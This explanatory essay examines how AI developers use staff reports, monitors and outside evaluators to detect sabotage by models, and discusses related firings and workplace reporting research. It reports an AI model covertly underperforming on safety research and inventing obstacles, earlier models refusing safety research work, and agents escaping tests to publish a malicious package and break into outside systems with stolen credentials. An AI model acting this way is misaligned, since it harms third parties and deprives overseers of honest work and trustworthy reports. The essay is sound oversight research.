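Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, from February 2026, assesses whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. Anthropic uses the term for cases where a model uses powerful access inside an organisation to tamper with its systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for instance by skewing the results of safety research. The main worry is a misaligned model that consistently pursues goals its developer did not intend and hides them.

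Nobody can yet read a model's goals reliably from its internal workings, so Anthropic relies on indirect evidence, including what its staff notice. Employees use Opus 4.6 heavily, often in sessions where they can see the commands it runs and the results. The model still got dates wrong and deleted files by accident, so if it had a hidden goal, it would probably reveal it by mistake to an employee, who would report it. A handful of clear cases could lead Anthropic to remove the model from important work or watch it much more closely. Neither employees nor automated monitors had found anything in real use that would contribute significantly to sabotage, and Anthropic counts this in the model's favour.

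Anthropic staff can press a thumbs-down button in the app or post in internal Slack feedback channels. Anthropic says they routinely do both, and are especially inclined to report problems in the first few days with a new model. A new model usually becomes the default several days or weeks after staff get it, so they are most alert to problems before they rely on it heavily. A fault that appears only in unusual circumstances may not turn up until they are used to the model.

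Anthropic also listed circumstances that would put its argument in doubt. One was using a new model in a setting where sabotage is clearly possible but "fewer than 25 technical staff have any meaningful visibility" into the model's behaviour. Anthropic did not explain why it chose 25.

Anthropic also used staff opinion as evidence about Opus 4.6's abilities. None of the 16 employees surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity varied widely, from 30% to 700%.

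Besides staff reports, Anthropic cites tests of the model's behaviour, automated monitoring and code review, and does not claim that any one of its safeguards gives strong assurance by itself. The approach goes back to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which came out with one review by colleagues and another by METR. The full pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) had a section on informal monitoring by staff during ordinary use.

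### What changed in April and August

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview. It separates whether the model would attempt something harmful from whether the attempt would succeed, and it treats early use by staff as evidence on the first question. Informal monitoring no longer has its own section. Automated monitoring comes first, followed by a short section on other ways of checking activity afterwards. The August report is arranged the same way.

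Staff also let Mythos Preview work more autonomously than any earlier Claude model, so they were less likely to be watching when it did something odd. Anthropic gave less weight to its good experience with earlier models because the jump in ability was larger than usual. It admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and rated the overall risk as very low but higher than before.

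By August Anthropic had added a formal review before staff could use a new model at all. According to thezvi, the company first tried its internal-only Model 2 in places with better controls. The review was short, consisted mostly of discussions among the main people involved, and relied largely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. thezvi also infers from the August report that people no longer do most of Anthropic's internal code reviews. In February, every change to the shared code still needed a human reviewer. If thezvi is right, the company has lost many chances for an employee to notice something.

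Anthropic also had Claude review the August report. According to The Next Web, the company gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code for the review. This was a good idea, because a reviewer with that access could compare the report's claims with what staff had posted. But Mythos 5 was one of the models being assessed, so a human reviewer with the same access would be more convincing.

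### What silence from staff can prove

If 25 people can see a model misbehave and each independently has a 10% chance of noticing and reporting it, the probability of at least one report is 93%. If each person's chance is 1%, the probability falls to 22%. Anthropic can therefore learn little from the number of staff who could see the behaviour unless it also knows how likely they are to notice and report it.

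Anthropic acknowledges that it put "only modest effort" into checking how reliable human reports are, and that it was not confident staff would report every important kind of problem.

Some of its own evidence suggests that staff often miss things. When Claude's coding tool asks permission to run a command, employees show little caution, probably because almost none of the commands they check turn out to be malicious. Most of them also let the tool make code changes and run simple commands without asking. This is understandable, because if an engineer approves 200 commands a day and one in 100,000 is harmful, she will see a harmful one about once in 500 working days, or roughly every two years. Her colleagues have the same experience and are likely to develop the same habits, so their chances of noticing aren't independent. If all 25 have stopped reading a certain kind of request, they are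 little more likely than one person to catch a harmful one.

Reports also lack a denominator, the number of occasions on which something could have gone wrong. A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. After 5,000 sessions without a report, the rate would be below about 0.06%, assuming staff report every failure. If they report only one in ten, the limit rises to about 0.6%, which would allow up to 600 failures a day in a company with 100,000 daily sessions.

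Ordinary use can also miss faults because employees mostly ask a model to do their work and seldom try to make it fail. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes refused to help with AI safety research for dubious reasons. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found this before the public release. Anthropic had not, although it uses its models heavily and does a lot of safety research. Anthropic says that such refusals were rare in its use and easy to get round, so staff may have met one, rephrased the request and carried on. Heavy use is good for finding faults that interrupt common tasks, but to find the rest, people have to create unusual situations deliberately.

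Even a good report may not lead to action. Anthropic is less likely to investigate a rare failure with no obvious path to catastrophe, and it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch a misaligned model. In August, Anthropic disclosed that human reviewers had wrongly rejected some automated warnings about flawed training exercises, and the exercises then stayed in use longer than they should have.

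Outside reviewers have not closed these gaps. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its confidence rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This is the same argument from heavy use, applied to a larger group of users who have even less reason than employees to report what they see.

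Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who reviewed the August report for METR, had little opportunity to test it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they explain that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version and that their review was relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. Reviewers who see only the report cannot tell whether it omits a complaint posted in Slack.

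### GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research

Staff reports can still catch what automated monitors miss. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, behaviour that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed.

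OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra on matched coding tasks framed either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. Because the tasks were matched, Astra's gap probably isn't due to safety research being harder.

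No employee could have measured that gap in a day's work. Someone who gave the model 20 items under each framing would expect it to complete two under one and about three under the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size, she would need nearly 500 items under each framing, assuming the items were independent. But employees could recognise how the model failed. A researcher who knows that a solution works will find it strange when the model discards it, even if she doesn't know how often this happens.

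OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful work, but it did not find the exact cause. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. It would also have been much easier for staff to report, since they would have known at once that the model was not trying.

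Anthropic had anticipated this kind of problem in its February report, which discusses sandbagging (deliberate poor performance by a model) and treats monitoring as only a weak protection against it. Anthropic was not confident that it could detect sandbagging by comparing the model's performance across areas of research, because the areas differ so much in difficulty. It thought selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard. Anthropic meant this as reassurance, but a fourfold delay would still be a significant problem for a safety team.

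The Astra case is good evidence that staff can notice subtle misbehaviour, but not of how often they do. OpenAI published an account of a concern that turned out to be real, and there would be no such account of problems that staff overlooked, or mentioned to a colleague and forgot.

### Internet access that nobody noticed

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into real systems during security evaluations. According to the office of US Representative Casar, Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

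The review grew in stages, which Anthropic set out in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026):

| Stage | Records searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July | About 141,000 transcripts of evaluations that might have had internet access | Three incidents |
| August | Further transcripts that the July search had missed | A fourth incident, from January |
| Wider search | About 481 million transcripts, of which software flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review | The same four incidents and no others as severe |

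Anthropic came across the missed transcripts while gathering material for METR. The four incidents involved seven runs in total, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library that programmers around the world use, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used a leaked login from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anyone who had read that transcript would have seen an obvious problem to report. But each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours with no person taking part, and developers run such evaluations many thousands of times. Anthropic acknowledged that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It had watched some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran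 automated checks on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

The January incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems during a test, weakens the February report's argument that dangerous behaviour would probably have come to Anthropic's attention. Anthropic did not know about the incident when it made that argument. thezvi makes a similar objection to the August report, asking whether a company that missed internet access in 141,006 runs can be sure it would notice a misaligned model.

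Anthropic found that the models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given and never tried to conceal what they did. The incidents therefore do not contradict its conclusion that Opus 4.6 had no hidden, consistent goal, but they undermine its confidence that it would have noticed one. The missing filters on the contractor platforms had also gone unnoticed, for eleven months. In August Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low because of the incidents, though it said its arguments probably still supported "very low".

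Many of Anthropic's technical staff may have been able to open those transcripts. The threshold of 25 would be more useful if it counted only people who regularly read a model's work.

### What a useful staff report records

A thumbs-down tells a developer that somebody was unhappy. To find out what happened, an investigator needs much of what a bounty judge needs, along with some details that matter particularly when the failure occurs in ordinary work. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to repair a program that is failing a test, and the agent deletes the test. Her report might look like this:

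| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Internal build of 3 March, with the standard system prompt |
| Prompt | "Fix the failing date test", with the whole session attached |
| Tools | Could edit files and run tests, with no internet access |
| What the model did | Deleted the test and announced that all tests had passed |
| Reason the model gave | The test was out of date |
| Provoked? | No, it happened during ordinary work |
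| Attempts | One |

The exact version matters because, as Anthropic notes, even a small amount of extra training can significantly change how a model behaves. A developer may have several versions in use under one name. Without the build date, the safety team could test a later version, see nothing wrong and close the case.

The tools a model has can also change the result. Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without asking. Better instructions reduced this when the model was writing code but not when it was operating a computer through the screen. If an engineer's report leaves out which tools the model had, the safety team may try the wrong fix.

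Attaching the whole session to a report lets investigators experiment with it, which a summary would not allow. Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the incident transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Opus 4.7 was significantly less likely to continue an attack when the added clues indicated that nobody had authorised it. Mythos 5's behaviour changed little when the clues only made it more obvious that the systems were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

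The report also separates the model's action from its explanation. Anthropic learned to make this distinction from its own mistake. In July it said that Claude had apparently attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September Anthropic thought that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and regretted making such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The engineer can likewise record the agent's claim that the test was out of date without deciding whether the agent really believed this or was making an excuse for taking a shortcut.

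What a report shows about a model depends on whether the employee provoked the behaviour. If the engineer had told the agent to make the tests pass at any cost, her report would show what the model does under pressure. Because she made an ordinary request, it shows something that could happen to any customer. Both are worth reporting, but a developer who doesn't separate them will misjudge how the model normally behaves. An employee who was probing should therefore say so, which is easier if a policy covers her.

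The number of attempts can change the meaning of a report completely. One failure in 5 attempts suggests a rate of 20%, and one in 5,000 suggests 0.02%. If customers make the same kind of request 100,000 times a day, those rates mean 20,000 failures or 20. The small test is also much less certain:

| Result | Estimated rate | Plausible range (95% confidence) | Failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
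| 1 failure in 5 | 20% | 0.5% to 72% | About 500 to 72,000 |
| 1 failure in 5,000 | 0.02% | 0.0005% to 0.11% | About 1 to 110 |

If a model fails once in five attempts, the problem could be very common or fairly uncommon, so the sensible next step is to run more attempts. One failure in 5,000 attempts gives a precise enough estimate of the rate to decide what to do. That decision depends on the harm, since a developer might accept 20 deleted tests a day but not 20 break-ins.

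These ranges apply only to planned tests in which someone counted every attempt. Suppose 1,000 employees each try a request five times and the model fails once. The person who saw the failure reports a rate of one in five, and the other 999 have nothing to report. Everyone has been honest, but the safety team receives a figure a thousand times too high. The engineer's report has the same problem, because she would not have written to anyone if the agent had repaired the program. The model clause already leaves repeat testing to the safety team, which should run her request again, say 20 times, and leave her original failure out of the count. If the agent deletes the test in three of those attempts, the estimate is 15%.

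Observations of good behaviour also need to be replicated. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an unreleased research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the systems were real. An employee who read that transcript might have reported it as a success. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, the model continued the attack in most cases.

A developer could also measure how often staff report what they see. One way is to have people read a random sample of sessions, count the failures, and check how many the original users reported. Another is to give staff a model with a harmless planted fault, much as companies send fake phishing emails to test their employees. Anthropic has tested its auditors in a similar way. It trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company, and a person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three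 without flagging either of two normal versions. But auditors, unlike ordinary users, know they are looking for something. If 40 ordinary users spent a week with a faulty model and six reported the fault, Anthropic could estimate the reporting rate at roughly 15%. At that rate, 25 independent observers would produce at least one report 98% of the time, though a real fault might be much harder to spot than a planted one.

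## OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers: who may be told what was found

Staff reports about a model normally stay inside the company. When an outside evaluator also needs them, someone has to decide which employees may talk to the evaluator and what they may share. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called mishandling sensitive information. Neither side has publicly suggested that any of them ran a test they should not have.

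### METR and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), and METR published its report on 26 August. OpenAI later referred members of Congress who asked about the incident to METR's work, among other sources, according to a follow-up letter from the Office of Representative Casar.

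Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI, so his job presumably included explaining the company's systems to outsiders. Balesni also worked on the investigation. He had earlier helped found Apollo Research, another evaluator, and was working across companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. Such monitoring currently depends largely on reading a model's written reasoning to see what it is planning. Wang co-led OpenAI's programme of safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough.

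### From the first report to OpenAI's reply

The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said that day that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). A day later, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) relayed reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI-safety organisation.

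On 8 October the three published a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. Together with their posts on X, it gives their side of each dismissal:

| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, given orally and not in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he made every effort to follow the policies of the time |
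| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported an accidental click within minutes |
| Balesni | None stated in the letter | His work with outsiders had senior support, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

Balesni wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

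OpenAI replied the next morning in an X post quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said its investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and it did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

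### Were the policies clear?

Both sides agree that OpenAI fired the three and gave their handling of information as the reason. OpenAI says the rules were clear at the time, but the three write that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that "internal policies were being developed in real time".

Both could be right. A general rule against sending confidential material outside without approval can be clear and still leave Korbak unsure whether his assignment to METR counted as approval. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the rule and the date it took effect. It may have good reasons to keep a personnel investigation private, but it could publish the rule without revealing anything about anyone who broke it.

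The letter has weak points. Having made "every effort" to follow a policy is a weaker claim than having followed it. Balesni worked "with the understanding" that senior people supported him and checked in with his managers, but the letter mentions no written approval, and a senior person may remember an understanding differently. He and Korbak relied mainly on their job roles, which give good protection only for work within the assignment.

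OpenAI's account is less specific. In Wang's case, the only publicly described violation is one click on an email. Dismissal looks very harsh if that was all, and OpenAI has not said what else, if anything, the pattern of misconduct included. Randal Schwartz used access that Intel had forgotten to remove, whereas Wang says she twice asked IT to remove hers.

As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published the policies, the investigation's findings, or a list of what the three shared and with whom, so outsiders cannot tell whether METR received anything it should not have. Two other allegations are unresolved. The three deny leaking material for an article in The Information on 1 September about whether OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor. They also mention a rumour about a board-level memo and say OpenAI never raised it with them.

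Their claim that former colleagues are now afraid to speak is plausible but second-hand, since they had already left when they made it. Even if OpenAI had a sound case against all three, an engineer who knows that it fired METR's main contact, but doesn't know which of his messages broke a rule, has an obvious reason to write to METR less often.

### Why permission to test is not permission to tell

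OpenAI's contracts with outside testers, excerpted in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), separate permission to test a model from permission to disclose the results. The company gave some testers early models, including versions with fewer safeguards, but it treated the output of unreleased models, and anything testers discovered by using them, as confidential. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing.

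Permission to test and permission to disclose guard against different harms. A test account and invented records limit the damage from a careless test, but a disclosure can't be taken back, and its harm depends on who receives it. The reporting engineer's novel-scene trick would help METR assess a model, but it would help a thief even more. Her transcript might also reveal details unrelated to the flaw, such as an unreleased model's name or the tools it can use. The team that runs the model may be well placed to judge whether her test is safe, but not what a competitor could learn from the result.

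This makes Balesni's precaution hard to assess. Removing sensitive details is good practice, but the person who wants to share the document decides what is sensitive. A paper on keeping AI models monitorable could omit every technical detail and still let a rival infer which designs OpenAI was considering. A review by a second reader with no stake in the project would have been an easy safeguard, but it is unclear from the letter whether there was one.

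A confidentiality agreement with METR, the evaluator, doesn't settle what Korbak could share with it either, because the agreement governs what METR may pass on to others. Even if being METR's contact allowed him to discuss records of the incident, it might not have allowed him to run the agents again.

### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the team's six members equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026)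 notes that they can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. This is a change from METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report, which the company could have vetoed.

Anthropic kept the power to redact. It argues that some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after the announcement, shows how much Anthropic can remove. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it took out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it could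 not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they were meant to hide.

Readers of such a report get METR's conclusion but have to trust METR for many of the reasons. Gyges (2026) argued against that trust in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a month before the arrangement began. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. These objections carry more weight when evidence is missing, because nobody else can check the work. Anthropic explains the cuts by saying the material could speed up other AI developers, which is believable for a report on how AI accelerates research. That explanation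 would be much less convincing if the same share of evidence were cut from a report on a failed safeguard.

### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise of employee-like access on 12 September. Ten days later the company published seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). They include a requirement that assessors give OpenAI time to fix a problem before publishing it. In their letter, the three researchers worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to narrow what auditors could see.

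OpenAI kept METR, which *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named on 16 November as one of four assessors, alongside Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The worry about narrower access has more support. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Nothing published shows that the dismissals caused the shortfall, and OpenAI may simply have found the pledge hard to keep.

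The terms for Apollo come from Mowshowitz's quotations and from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people, with ongoing access pledged | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many past transcripts |
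| Publication | Its risk assessments, with no company veto | Two reports | One report, with no results from internal-only models |
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information, in the November assessment | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the assessor may reveal about redactions | That they happened, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

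METR's planned work at OpenAI includes searching the company's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. METR would set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

These terms give assessors more freedom than OpenAI's 2025 contracts, which required written approval before any publication. Transluce can also report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and the complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies the three researchers wrote to. The ban on publishing results from internal-only models is a serious limit, because the public has no other way to examine those models. The committee will presumably see those results, but it would then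 have to decide whether to act on them.

### What an employee may tell an assessor

The published terms of both arrangements set out what assessors may see and publish, but they do not list what an ordinary employee may share. OpenAI's terms come closer because they cover conversations. OpenAI has approved certain employees in advance to talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo cannot publish information based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

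Suppose the reporting engineer works at OpenAI and mentions her novel-scene trick to an Apollo evaluator in the canteen without advance approval. The evaluator must bring in OpenAI before discussing it further, so she can't talk in confidence. If OpenAI agrees to the conversation, Apollo may be able to reproduce the trick on a model it can reach, in which case it needs no attestation. But suppose she also wants to tell Apollo that her manager ignored her report. No experiment can confirm that, so unless Apollo finds a document, it can publish the claim only if OpenAI attests to it. The attestation rule is a sensible way to keep rumours out of a technical report, but it works badly for complaints about how a company treats its findings.

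Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Von Arx values interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and can request official statements about things they learn informally.

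At Anthropic, METR's broader access leaves a similar gap. Even if an evaluator can open a document, the engineer who wrote it can't tell from that access whether she is allowed to explain it or volunteer a related one. Either company may have internal guidance on this. Policies on raising concerns are unlikely to fill the gap, since they deal with suspected wrongdoing and most conversations with an evaluator are routine work.

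The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. An employer could do this by adding a short sharing clause to its testing policy. Under the clause, named contacts may give an evaluator anything within the written scope of the assessment. Other employees, and contacts who want to share more than that, need approval from a named reviewer, who answers within one working day and keeps a record. Material meant for a competitor always goes to the reviewer, even after the sender has removed sensitive details. Anyone who opens or sends something by mistake and reports it promptly faces no discipline. The clause does not limit anyone's legal right to go to a regulator.

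Under such a clause, OpenAI could have compared Korbak's messages with the agreed scope of METR's investigation. Balesni would have had a recorded answer to rely on, and Wang's prompt report would have protected her if events happened as she describes. But the clause would slow people down. A contact may get dozens of questions a day during an incident, and waiting until the next day for each answer would make the investigation useless. The written scope therefore has to be broad enough to cover most of those questions, so the company has to decide early how much it is willing to tell the evaluator.

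## What workplace research says about blame, deterrence and reporting

Before an employee reports a flaw, she has to guess how her employer will react. Researchers have studied for decades how people make that guess and whether the threat of punishment stops them from breaking rules. The research was done mostly in hospitals, airlines and offices, and little of it concerns AI.

### Staff who build their own security

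Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational company in the US and Britain. Of these, 108 took active steps to protect the company's information, but many also broke its security rules, usually because the rules got in the way of their work. The paper uses "shadow security" to mean protections that staff devise for themselves when they think they can't follow the official policy.

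In one team, a new colleague borrowed other people's logins because his own access took about four months to arrive, by which time he was about to leave. Another 37 participants wrote down passwords they rarely used and then tried to keep the paper safe. One employee moved files on an unencrypted memory stick and deleted them afterwards, although an attacker can often recover deleted files. Line managers tended to tolerate these workarounds. They cared about getting the work done too, and the three managers in the study had received no security training.

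Eight participants had reported concerns through official channels and felt that these went unnoticed, including one who had pointed out that a contractor's laptop still held a director's information. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that a lack of complaints does not mean security is working as the company intended. The same caution applies to AI developers that cite a lack of staff reports as evidence that a model is safe.

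The participants volunteered through a company newsletter and received about $40 each, so the sample may overrepresent people who care about security. The interviewers did not press anyone to confess, so the counts probably understate rule-breaking. These employees broke rules to finish their work, whereas the reporting engineer acted out of curiosity. The ignored reports are the closest parallel to her situation, since someone who expects a report to change nothing has little reason to write one.

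### Why better-led hospital units recorded more errors

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) expected well-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors. Over six months, investigators looked for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals, using patients' charts, ward visits and confidential reports. The units' rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 detected errors per thousand patient days. Edmondson also surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, of whom 159 responded. Units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly tended to have more detected errors, with a rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would be a perfect match).

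Edmondson's explanation is that the number of detected errors depends both on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them. Two further results support this. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that came to light only through voluntary reports, but 0.31 for errors that investigators also found in the charts. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. That ranking closely matched the error rates, although one unit was clearly out of place.

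Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) quotes a nurse from one of the punitive units, who felt like "a two-year-old who had been bad". Edmondson told the magazine that the differences were very local and had a lot to do with particular doctors and nurse managers. A company-wide promise not to punish testers may therefore mean little to an engineer whose own manager reacts badly to bad news. The open units had what later research calls psychological safety, the belief that people can raise mistakes and concerns without suffering for it.

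Eight units is a very small sample, and Edmondson concedes that the study could not separate the errors people made from the errors they reported. An AI company could separate the two by planting the same harmless fault in every team's model, because any difference in the teams' reports would then come from noticing or reporting.

*Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams* (2026), a survey of research on a group much closer to AI engineers, links blame-oriented cultures with less communication and participation. This is an association, and causation could partly run the other way, since teams that communicate badly may also have more failures to blame people for.

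### Do monitoring and penalties reduce misuse?

Deterrence theory, which comes from criminology, predicts that people will break a rule less often if they expect punishment to be likely, harsh and quick. D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta (2009), in *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse*, tested a version of it on 269 computer users from eight companies. Users who knew about security policies, training and computer monitoring were less inclined to misuse the company's systems. The expected severity of punishment had more effect than its likelihood, and the effect varied with people's moral standards. However, the study relied on what people said they intended to do, and someone planning to steal a model's weights is unlikely to disclose that in a questionnaire.

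Later results conflict. *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior* lists 53 papers from 2000 to 2022, 49 of which relied entirely on self-reports. Several found that the likelihood of getting caught mattered but the severity of the punishment did not, the reverse of the 2009 result. Others found no effect from either.

Some of the papers in that list are a problem for an employer that wants to stop probing with threats. D'Arcy and Hovav found in another 2009 study that training and monitoring had less effect on people who were good with computers, a group that presumably includes most of the staff who would try a jailbreak. Li and colleagues (2010) found that harsh penalties made employees less willing to comply if they had moderate or strong personal objections to misusing the internet. Posey and colleagues (2011) linked monitoring to more computer abuse.

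Colleagues may have more influence than the company. Guo and Yuan (2012) found that disapproval within the workgroup deterred security violations, and that the organisation's penalties had no significant additional effect once they accounted for this. Peer pressure also influenced one participant at the multinational, who got used to locking the computer because a teammate would otherwise turn the screen upside down.

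Trang and Brendel (2019) pooled the studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research*. They found that sanctions reduce rule-breaking overall, and that deterrence theory works better for malicious behaviour. They reason that a person planning a theft weighs the gain against the risk, while a well-meaning rule-breaker often doesn't. If so, the threat of dismissal should influence the thief more than either of the curious engineers.

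The best evidence for monitoring comes from people's actual behaviour. *Cleaning House* examines 392 restaurants belonging to five firms that installed software to detect staff theft at different times, which allowed a comparison between restaurants that had it and those that did not yet. Theft fell and productivity rose. This strongly supports monitoring for theft, but a restaurant worker who steals has no useful discovery to report, so the firms lost no useful reports by frightening staff.

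An employer that frightens curious engineers may lose some of their voluntary help. *The Impacts of Internet Monitoring on Employees' Cyberloafing and Organizational Citizenship Behavior* (Jiang, Siponen and colleagues, 2024) studied employees before and after the introduction of internet monitoring. Personal browsing fell at first, but the effect had gone four months later. Staff also did less voluntary work beyond their formal duties, and the part that benefited the organisation itself had still not recovered by then. Reporting a flaw that nobody asked you to look for is voluntary work of this kind. However, staff may resent monitoring of their browsing more than logging of what they ask an internal model.

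### Unapproved use of AI

Researchers use the term "shadow AI" for AI use outside what an employer has approved. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 48,000 people worldwide, in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies and 61% avoided revealing when they had used it.

*Detecting Shadow AI* reports that, in a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) cites the same survey for the claim that 53% of employees do not disclose their AI use to their employers. The second claim is stronger, because people who are reluctant to admit using AI for their most important tasks may still disclose other uses.

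Bans do not necessarily stop people from using AI. For *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), researchers interviewed blind and low-vision software professionals. Eight worked for companies that disallowed generative AI, and some of them used it secretly. One participant, to whom other employees sometimes reported, had ignored colleagues' AI use when it seemed responsible, much as the managers at the multinational did. These professionals may depend on AI tools more than most staff, so they may be more willing to defy a ban.

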